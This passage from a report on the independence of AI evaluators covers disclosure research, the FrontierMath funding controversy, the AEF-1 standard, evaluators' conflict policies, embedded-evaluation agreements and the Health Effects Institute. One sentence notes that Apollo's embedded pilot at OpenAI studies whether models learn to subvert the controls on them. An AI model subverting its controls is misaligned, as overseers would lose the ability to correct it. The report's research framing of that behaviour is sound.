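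In some other experiments, disclosure did reduce bias, because people could see how good an adviser's earlier advice had been or could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that they made it unrealistically clear who had lied. Cain had an earlier result to defend, but the objection applies well to AI evaluation. An evaluator who chooses the more alarming of two reasonable thresholds hasn't lied, and readers can't prove that the choice was wrong.

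Unlike the students, AI evaluators have professional standards to uphold. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers thought they were expected to put clients first, and increase it when they thought self-interest was normal. Cain and Banker reply that this evidence covers deliberate lying, not the unintentional bias that is more common in medicine. Unintentional bias is also the more plausible worry about evaluators, so a strong commitment to accuracy may not be enough to protect them.

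### Advisers who can refuse a conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. The person receiving the advice saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the correct number.

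In the first of three experiments, every adviser had a conflict, earning $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100 dots. Advisers again exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, overstating the number by an average of 92 dots, compared with 29 without disclosure. People who knew about the conflict also trusted the advice less, rating it 2.98 out of 5, compared with 3.48 among those who didn't know.

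In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn either $5 if the estimate was accurate, which removed the conflict, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The third experiment gave a different group of advisers the same choice and let some of them decide whether to disclose it.

| Experiment and rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average overstatement (dots) | Estimates within 10 dots |
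|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| Second, mandatory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| Third, no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| Third, mandatory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| Third, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% |

The advice improved because fewer advisers accepted the conflict. In the third experiment, those who did accept it overstated the number of dots by about 146 under mandatory disclosure and 144 without disclosure, so having to disclose the conflict didn't make them more honest. Under mandatory disclosure, people gave the advice a trust rating of 3.91 when the adviser disclosed refusing the conflict and 2.86 when the adviser disclosed accepting it. When disclosure was voluntary, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict chose to say so.

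Whether this applies to an AI evaluator depends on how easily it can turn money down. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies and can tell readers so, much like the advisers who had nothing to declare. An evaluator that depends on one large donor is closer to the advisers in the first experiment. In the second experiment, refusing the conflict cost an adviser about $1.50 on average, whereas an evaluator that refused its largest donor could have to close.

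In their test of voluntary disclosure, Sah and Loewenstein also explicitly told people when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of an evaluator's report don't usually get that help, and may not notice that a funding statement is missing.

### Peer reviewers who saw authors' disclosures

Even expert readers may not use a disclosure. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally doesn't show authors' disclosures to peer reviewers. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the journal sent the disclosures to a randomly chosen half of reviewers. 838 people reviewed 1,480 manuscripts, and the main analysis covered the 888 manuscripts that had reviews from both groups.

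Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had reported a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26. The journal's editors had typically said that it would take a difference of 0.4 to change their decision about a manuscript, so the trial rules out a drop in scores that large.

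In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the information remembered seeing it, and reviewers in general strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. The doctors in Kesselheim's study did mark down company-funded trials, but they knew they were in a study of funding.

Some reviewers may have been right not to change their scores. Of the 525 manuscripts with a reported conflict, only 115 mentioned money from a company, while many others mentioned government or university grants, which gave reviewers little reason for suspicion. But scores for the 115 barely differed either (2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without). Nonprofit funding is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator's donors, and the 118 manuscripts with such funding scored slightly higher with disclosure, though the trial was too small to compare types of funder reliably.

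John and colleagues' explanation is that nobody had told reviewers whether to respond to a conflict by recommending rejection, checking the methods more carefully or asking for another expert. Some disclosures were also too vague to be useful. The researchers couldn't classify the funding of 75 manuscripts, mostly because authors had written something like "multiple grants". A legislator's assistant who reads that an AI evaluation had "philanthropic support" learns similarly little about its funding.

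### The FrontierMath affair

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished math problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI then relied mainly on grants from Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $13.2 million since June 2022. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark in an acknowledgment added to its paper.

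Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems hadn't known that OpenAI was funding it. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this in a January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but hadn't done so systematically or named the company. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3.

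The fuller account in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* shows that the contract was only part of the problem. Epoch AI had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the launch of o3. OpenAI was therefore partly responsible for keeping its name from the public. But Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, because the contract had never prevented that.

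OpenAI's interest in the benchmark went beyond sponsoring it. The company owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. It would receive those 50 problems without their solutions, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no AI company had. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

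Besiroglu's first reply described the holdout set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", which suggested that it already existed and that OpenAI wouldn't see the problems. Epoch AI was still preparing the set. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

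Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people on LessWrong pointed out that a company could still use the problems to compare versions of a model during development and keep the best ones. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access in training o3. People who saw the 25% score before Epoch AI's explanation in January had no way of knowing that OpenAI had the answers to most of the problems, though none of this is evidence that it cheated.

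Epoch AI conceded it had made a mistake. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and refused any agreement that kept contributors uninformed. The organization promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both to the public without waiting to be asked. It now lists the OpenAI contract among its collaborations but doesn't give the amount.

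Some people were angrier about the secrecy than the money. One LessWrong user wrote that OpenAI's payment and its access to the solutions weren't a problem, but that people would stop trusting Epoch AI because it had concealed them. This fits Zhang's finding that Trump supporters lost more trust in *Nature* if its endorsement of Biden surprised them, although a few forum comments are much weaker evidence than an experiment.

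Epoch AI's funders and clients stayed with it. According to Epoch AI, Open Philanthropy gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked with it on FrontierMath projects in 2026. But these organisations could question Epoch AI directly, while most people who read about a FrontierMath score have to rely on what Epoch AI publishes.

### What a useful funding statement contains

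OpenAI's payment created a different kind of conflict from a shared funder, but in both cases readers learn very little from the donor's or sponsor's name. They need to know how much influence the funder could have and in which direction. Epoch AI's funding statement is among the most detailed of any AI evaluator's, but it omits much of this information.

| What to disclose about a shared funder | What readers can learn from it | What Epoch AI publishes |
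|---|---|---|
| Amount and dates | How large the gift is and when it may need renewing | Amounts for most donations of $70,000 or more, but not for company contracts |
| Share of the evaluator's budget | Whether the evaluator could survive without the donor | Nothing |
| Conditions | Whether the donor can affect the work or its publication | General principles, but not the terms of each grant |
| The donor's advocacy grants on AI | Whether the donor's campaigns would benefit from alarming findings | Nothing |
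| The donor's stakes in the companies tested | Whether the donor would lose money from damaging findings | Its own investments in AI stocks, but not its donors' |

A disclosed amount is most useful when readers can compare it with the evaluator's budget. Epoch AI hasn't said how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but one person on LessWrong estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to produce. If OpenAI paid that much, its payment equalled between a tenth and a half of Open Philanthropy's $4.1 million grant to Epoch AI in 2024. Losing $400,000 would have been an inconvenience, but losing $2 million might have forced Epoch AI to dismiss staff.

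Evaluators should disclose the conditions attached to their funding, including who chooses the projects, whether the donor sees drafts, who owns the test materials and who can see them, and whether any part of the agreement is secret. Disclosing the size of OpenAI's payment would not have revealed that OpenAI had the solutions. If there are no conditions, the evaluator should say so, because an unrestricted grant gives a donor less control than one that pays for a particular test.

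The evaluator should name the advocacy groups that the donor supports and state what they want from AI policy and how much the donor gave them over the same period. A donor that spends $50 million on research and $100,000 on a campaign has less reason to want alarming results than one that spends $100,000 on research and $50 million on a campaign. Readers also need to know about the donor's shares in AI companies, which AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed, as Bak-Coleman complained. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it can ask before accepting a grant and tell readers if a donor refuses to answer.

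All of this can fit in a short paragraph at the front of a report. A hypothetical evaluator might write that a foundation gave it $3 million in 2026, or 60% of its income, to use for any purpose, and that the foundation had no right to see drafts. It would add that the foundation gave $4 million that year to two groups campaigning for a law requiring licences for frontier AI models, and that the foundation owns about $500 million of shares in the company whose model the report tests. A reader would then know to check whether the report exaggerates the risks of AI in general or is lenient towards that company.

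The statement should also help readers decide what to check, which John's reviewers had to work out for themselves. The invented evaluator could list the tests it considered but didn't run, explain how it set its thresholds, and say whether the foundation suggested any of them. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) recommends involving an outside party in disclosures and encouraging people to deliberate. For example, an accountant could confirm the figures, and a legislative committee could receive the funding statement several days before a hearing.

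Readers couldn't judge from any of this how much to discount a finding, so an evaluator can't rely on disclosure to restore their trust. But it can write the disclosure before accepting the money, while it can still refuse the grant or ask for better terms. If Epoch AI had done this before signing with OpenAI, it would have had to explain to its mathematicians why an AI company would own their problems and why it couldn't name that company.

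## What rules have AI evaluators set for themselves, and what do the rules miss?

Most of the rules that AI evaluators have set for themselves guard against pressure from AI companies. They cover payments from those companies, shares in them and jobs at them. If the rules cover donors that also fund advocacy, they do so only through broad conflict-of-interest clauses, which each evaluator interprets for itself.

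### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, on 4 December 2025. Titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, it is roughly 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with a report. Some of the people behind the standard also have to meet it. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* lists AEF-1 among the standards to which METR staff contributed.

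These are the clauses that bear most directly on money and personal ties:

| Section of AEF-1 | Requirement | Whose influence it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under test had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The company's |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes a conflict of interest policy and follows it | Depends on the policy |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Anyone's |
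| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the company holds in it | Competitors' |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor | The company's and its competitors' |

An evaluator that a company controls can't satisfy section 2.2 by disclosing that control. Section 2.4, however, requires only disclosure. If an engineer who tests an OpenAI model also worked one day a week for Google, the evaluator would have to report this, and readers would have to decide how much it mattered.

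The word "control" also leaves out weaker forms of influence. A company that gives an evaluator free use of its models, or provides a tenth of the evaluator's income, has some influence over the evaluator but probably doesn't control it.

In the table, only the opening words of section 2.4 are broad enough to cover a donor, and the evaluator must judge whether a tie is a potential conflict and whether it is relevant. Under the National Academies' definition, a donor's campaign can create a conflict even if it never sways the evaluator. But an evaluator that thinks of conflicts as owning shares or holding second jobs might not consider its donors' other grants.

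### Two completed checklists

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) gives three examples of early adoption of AEF-1. Transluce used it for an evaluation on mental health, METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, refers to it in its principles.

METR's report covered OpenAI and came with a completed AEF-1 checklist. One contributor, Tom Cunningham, had left OpenAI and then joined METR, and Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist doesn't mention this. It didn't have to, because the checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor, and Cunningham no longer did.

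When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the same question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures in that report as his source for the talks, so METR had told readers more than the question required. But someone who read only the checklist could easily have concluded that nobody on the team had anything to gain from pleasing Anthropic.

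Precise questions still have an advantage over a general promise to manage conflicts. A journalist can prove that a "No" was false, but it is very hard to prove that an evaluator didn't take its conflicts seriously. Precise questions might also change what evaluators do. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers who had to disclose a conflict often avoided it, so an evaluator that had to report an employee's talks about a new job might first move that employee to another project. But it has no such incentive to address a tie that the checklist leaves out.

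### How the evaluators' own policies differ

AEF-1 allows evaluators to set very different rules for themselves. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research disagree even about whether an AI company should pay for its own evaluation.

| Subject | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Has accepted none | Allows it with disclosure, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Generally asks for a market rate |
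| Gifts from AI companies' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue | Published norms don't cover them |
| Free computing or model use | Accepts large amounts | May accept it, and discloses it in the research that uses it | Published norms don't cover it |
| Staff with conflicts | Reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Removes anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it | Removes anyone with a financial interest in the company |

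METR's conflict policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, includes a test for staff working on a risk assessment. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflicts they have and what they contributed, then asks whether publishing all of this would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. Because the test considers each person's contribution, the same tie can be acceptable in one role and not in another. Someone whose brother works at OpenAI might safely check the labels on a report's graphs, but probably shouldn't decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

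The test resembles the SEC's standard of a reasonable investor, and it can catch old jobs, job talks and friendships that AEF-1's questions leave out. But METR has to guess how outsiders would react, and people in a small field may be so used to close ties that they no longer notice what would bother a stranger. METR has disclosed, for instance, that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, but Gyges thinks this disclosure understates how close the two groups are. METR could reduce the guesswork by asking a dozen people with no connection to AI whether the details would make them trust the assessment less.

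The test also concerns staff members' conflicts of interest, while a donor who campaigns is tied to the whole organisation. So Bak-Coleman extends the test beyond its scope when he applies it to the network of donors, companies and evaluators. But the reasoning behind it applies to donors too. If METR cares whether an employee's shares would reduce a reasonable person's trust, it is hard to see why it wouldn't ask the same about a major donor's shares or campaigns.

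The policies on gifts also have gaps. METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its rule doesn't mention outside investors or former employees who have kept their shares. An early Anthropic investor who never worked there could still donate.

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. It counts donors as employees only if they worked for an AI company when they gave. A donation from a researcher who had just left Anthropic wouldn't be part of the 32%, even if the money came from selling Anthropic shares. The published figures are therefore a minimum for the share of Transluce's revenue that came from AI industry wealth, though Transluce deserves credit for publishing them. It also promises to disclose, with each evaluation of a particular system, whether it has received money from the developer, the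 developer's immediate competitors or employees of either.

Free computing is easier to overlook because both METR and Transluce distinguish it from funding. METR can truthfully write that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, even though it uses free tokens. Transluce's policy defines funding as money, so accepting computing credits would not change its revenue percentages. Both could solve this by publishing what the free computing would have cost. An evaluator with a $10 million budget and $3 million in free tokens would then report both numbers, and readers could see how much it would lose if a company cut off the supply.

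Apollo accepts fees, but it rejects other grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. That makes sense, because a fee pays for a defined piece of work, whereas an extra grant could be an unstated reward for a favourable report. Keeping fees at the market rate also matters, since an inflated fee could serve the same purpose. The rule covers organisations that Apollo evaluates, so it wouldn't normally apply to grants from a foundation.

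### The evaluators' own policy work

Some evaluators also try to influence policy themselves. Epoch AI has the simplest rule, which is not to lobby or recommend policies. METR has policy staff, and in March 2025 it sent the White House's science office a list of suggested priorities for the government's AI Action Plan. It also helps AI companies write their safety policies and, under a paid contract, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most capable models.

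Apollo Research has a governance team that turns its technical work into advice for governments. *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) describes policy submissions and recommendations that the team prepared over six months. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Much of this isn't lobbying under the US tax rules, and it would be strange to forbid the people who test AI systems from telling legislators what they found. But recommending a policy gives an evaluator a reason to want its findings to support that policy. An evaluator that had urged governments to require a safeguard might find it awkward to report that the safeguard doesn't work.

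The conflict rules in the table above don't deal with this. Apollo Research comes closest in its separate norms on science communication, where it promises policy proposals that are "justifiable" and grounded in its work. That protects the quality of its advice, but the danger to an evaluation is that the advice will influence the test. A short list of relevant policy positions at the front of each report would let readers check for that influence. METR might have to review its confidentiality rules first, because *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists policy work as a subject that can be confidential.

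Epoch AI's rule avoids most of these problems, and outsiders can easily check it. But it covers only what Epoch AI does. Coefficient Giving, its main donor, could pay another group to campaign with Epoch AI's figures without Epoch AI breaking the rule.

### The terms for working inside AI companies

Evaluators also have to negotiate the rules that come with access to companies. The AI Evaluator Forum set out its demands in a letter of 18 September 2026, after the heads of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators. More than 200 people have signed the letter as individuals. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and academics with no obvious stake in the outcome, but also the heads of evaluators that might get the work, such as Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt.

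Under the letter's condition on independence, a frontier AI company may not own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator must keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce its conflicts, and refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings. The rule on payments applies to any funder, so an evaluator would also have to refuse a foundation's bonus for alarming results.

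In their letter, the signatories ask each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and to let them explain where they disagree. This is one of the few proposals that could reduce bias from any source, including the evaluators' own beliefs. It would help less if the same donors supported all the evaluators, and the signatories don't ask for evaluators with different funders.

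The letter also asks that evaluators have as much access as senior employees who do comparable work, and that they be able to communicate directly with the company's board. Companies could redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and would keep their funding even if they published something unflattering.

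That last demand concerns retaliation by the companies. An evaluator might also lose a donor's support by reporting that a model is safer than the donor believes, and the letter offers no similar protection against that. Long, unrestricted foundation grants are an obvious way to protect evaluators from companies, so meeting the demand could make evaluators more dependent on their donors.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, goes a long way towards meeting the forum's terms. Anthropic can't veto reports by the six METR staff who have employee-like access, though it can require narrow redactions. This is a large change from METR's early work with AI companies, when it needed their permission to report what it had learned. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

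In November 2026, OpenAI described its own agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has access within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

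"Confidential information" could cover more than the forum's list does. For example, an internal message in which a manager dismisses a safety concern is probably confidential, but it isn't intellectual property, and publishing it might not endanger anyone's privacy or security. A delay could also hold back a warning until after a model's release. Even an evaluator who is free to refuse a delay may agree to it in the hope of being invited back.

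Apollo could face real pressure of that kind in its part of the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. After four months, OpenAI can presumably decide whether to continue.

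OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers know what a reassuring finding didn't cover. For example, if OpenAI refused to show Apollo some training records, Apollo could say so, even if it could not describe the records.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around a developer's safety claims and publicly report whether the evidence supports them. If a company states its claim before the evaluation starts, neither the evaluator nor its donor can quietly change the question after seeing the results. But a company might avoid an embarrassing test by never making the relevant claim, so evaluators would need the right to add claims of their own.

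### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on evaluators' independence, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. He responded to the standard in a second essay, published on 3 December 2026. He describes the standard as full of loopholes and complains that its 39 references are nearly all about AI, even though medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades.

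Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment. Journals usually ask about past ties as well as current ones. The science journal *PNAS* asks about the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1's question would miss an evaluator who left OpenAI last week, or a consultant whose contract has ended. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, is listed as a contributor in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote the Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The forum could fix this by replacing "simultaneously" with a fixed period.

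He is also right that the question doesn't cover job talks. These may matter more than a past job, because the evaluator has something to gain from the company while assessing it. METR's disclosure was better than silence, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the talks had affected the assessment. METR could have removed the problem by taking the person off the team.

The wording of section 2.2 supports Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors. It forbids control only by the company being tested, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching that section. The closest real case is Goodfire, which evaluates OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the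 case illustrates what the rule permits but isn't evidence of abuse.

Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let an employee with such ties help run the tests but not interpret the results.

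The objection about family ties is harder to settle with a list. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the checklist would catch this. Transluce's minimum rule wouldn't either, because it covers financial interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant, but not a sibling. It might also miss a spouse who sits unpaid on a company's board, because it doesn't count a spouse's job as a conflict. METR's reasonable-person test is better suited to these cases because it doesn't require a list of every relationship in advance.

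Wanting future access is also a conflict of interest, but every evaluator that hopes to be invited back has it, so a checklist question about it would always get the same answer. Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 can't address this conflict, and he is probably right, since only the terms of access can. The forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation, but a company that declined to renew a four-month pilot could give many innocent reasons.

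Bak-Coleman's final objection is that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. In his example, the founder's father invests in the AI company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. Section 2.2 doesn't apply, because the father isn't the company under test. The opening words of section 2.4 arguably do, since a donor's large stake is a potential conflict that bears on the evaluation. An evaluator that didn't disclose the stake could then answer every specific question correctly and still breach the standard. Bak-Coleman writes only that no specific prompt would catch the conflict, which is consistent with this reading.

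His evidence shows that the checklist is too narrow, but it doesn't support his claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". To support that claim, he would need to show that a tie had changed an evaluation's findings, and he doesn't. The gaps he identifies would give outsiders less reason to trust an evaluation, whether or not its conclusions were sound.

### How the rules treat a donor that also funds advocacy

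The invented evaluator from the previous section shows what the rules miss. Its main donor, a foundation, had no right to see drafts, but it also paid for a campaign to license frontier AI models and owned shares in the company under test. Suppose the evaluator also applied the strictest relevant rules of its peers:

| Rule | Would it block the grant or reveal the campaign? |
|---|---|
| AEF-1's ban on control by the company under test | No, because the foundation isn't that company |
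| AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts | It would reveal the campaign only if the evaluator considered it a relevant conflict |
| METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees | No, unless an employee directed the grant |
| Transluce's ban on editorial control by funders | No, because the foundation has no such control |
| Apollo's ban on extra grants from organisations it evaluates | No, because the evaluator doesn't test the foundation |
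| Epoch AI's rule against lobbying | No, because the donor's campaigns are separate |
| The forum's ban on payment that depends on findings | No, unless the foundation tied the grant to a result |

The evaluator could follow all seven rules without ever telling readers about the campaign. The rules would prevent the foundation from editing the report or making payment conditional on an alarming result. But the evaluator would still know what the foundation hoped to hear and that the grant would eventually need renewing.

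Evaluators had good reasons to begin with rules about AI companies. The evidence that company money is associated with favourable results is much stronger than any evidence about donors with a cause, and companies control the access evaluators need. But critics on the American right are mainly worried about donors, so an evaluator can't answer them by showing that it takes no money from Anthropic.

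Adding two questions to the AEF-1 checklist would close most of this gap. The first is whether any donor that supplied at least 10% of the evaluator's income in the past 48 months had also paid for advocacy on AI policy. The second is whether any such donor owned shares in the company under test or its competitors. An evaluator that answered yes would give names and approximate amounts. An evaluator that gets some of its money through a pooled fund, as METR does, may not know who all its donors are, so the form should allow the answer "unknown".

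## How have research bodies funded by both industry and government kept or lost credibility?

One answer to distrust of a sponsor is to add a second sponsor that would prefer the opposite result. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, has done this since 1980, taking money from vehicle manufacturers and from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them. It kept the confidence of both through a bitter dispute over whether fine soot kills people. The tobacco industry's research bodies and a US government trial of moderate drinking ended in disgrace despite rules meant to keep sponsors away from the science.

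### Why carmakers and their regulator paid for research together

In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle manufacturers test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on bad terms, and each side used research mainly to defend itself. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, called this "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding in his talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives spent 1978 and 1979 looking for research that both sides could trust, and launched HEI in 1980.

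The EPA and the carmakers both had something to gain from funding studies jointly, because neither could as easily dismiss a study it had helped pay for. The EPA would have discounted a carmaker's study that found exhaust harmless, and the carmakers would have done the same to an EPA study that found harm.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has typically received half its core budget from the EPA and half from industry (28 companies in 2000). The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board members, so either can block a partisan. Board members have no affiliation with the sponsors, according to *Our mission*, a page from HEI Energy, the HEI programme that studies oil and gas production. The board appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors.

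Sponsors can influence which subjects HEI studies, because HEI consults them, along with other groups and scientists, when it writes a research plan every five years. They have no part in what follows. HEI Energy, which copies its parent's structure, describes the process in these steps:

1. A research committee picks a question and publicly invites proposals.
2. A panel of specialists judges the proposals' scientific quality, and the committee recommends which to fund.
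3. The board checks that the selection was fair and independent.
4. The research committee oversees each study while it runs.
5. The investigators write a report of everything they found, positive and negative.
6. A separate review committee, which had no role in choosing or overseeing the study, writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
7. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge.

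HEI has two committees because people who have chosen a study and supervised it for three years won't want to call it weak. The review committee has no such attachment to the study. Publishing every result also prevents the selective publication that accounted for most of the bias Oostrom measured in drug trials. HEI's investigators can also publish in journals, but they must still report every analysis they ran to HEI in full.

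HEI takes no policy positions. Greenbaum explained that the board feared people would see any later result as a defence of a position HEI had already taken. But he also said that HEI would have failed if nobody used its work to make better decisions.

One weakness of joint funding is that both sponsors might want to avoid the same question. An agency and an industry that have fought over an expensive rule may not want to learn years later that it achieved nothing. But the Health Effects Institute does fund studies of whether rules worked, and some of the findings are unflattering. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes one study in which short-term local measures against traffic congestion appeared to do little to prevent harm to newborns, while national limits on exhaust had probably helped.

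In 1986, Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to examine HEI. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective, and GAO found no reason to stop funding it. The EPA was getting $2 of research for each federal dollar, roughly what equal contributions from industry would produce.

GAO's assessment came too early to prove much. HEI had 49 projects under way but had completed only four, so the officials were mostly expressing confidence in an arrangement that had not yet worked against either side's interests. A sponsor that can't commission a particular study will also sometimes not get the one it needs. GAO reported that the EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and suggested that more open discussion could increase the number of projects both sides considered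 relevant.

### The Six Cities dispute

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A study using American Cancer Society (ACS) records of 552,138 adults found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities. In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these results to set new national limits on fine particles.

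The limits threatened to be expensive, and industry attacked the evidence. The American Petroleum Institute was among the groups that "blasted the two studies", according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. Some critics raised scientific objections, suggesting that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, or that a few years of pollution measurements couldn't represent a lifetime's exposure. Others wanted the raw data, which Harvard would not release because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes how the study's lead author, Douglas Dockery, arrived in Washington to testify and met protesters who worked for an industry-backed group, wearing white lab coats and carrying signs telling Harvard to release the data.

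Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed the EPA to have the data opened to other analysts, and the EPA pressed Harvard and the ACS. In April 1997, a Harvard dean wrote to Greenbaum and offered HEI full access for an independent reanalysis. The ACS later did the same. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) explains in detail how HEI chose who would see the records.

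HEI's board first appointed nine experts, led by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, to supervise the work. It ruled out anyone who had worked on the two studies but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board commented on the plan and early progress. Its members included employees of Mobil, General Motors, the EPA, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association, as well as Frederick Lipfert, another published critic.

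HEI let critics help decide what to check, but it did not let anyone with a declared side do the calculations. Thirteen teams applied, and Upton's panel screened them for three conflicts of interest: research designed to advance an advocacy position on the particle limits, close ties to Harvard or the original authors, and involvement in writing the EPA's review of the evidence. It chose a team drawn mainly from Canadian universities and led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

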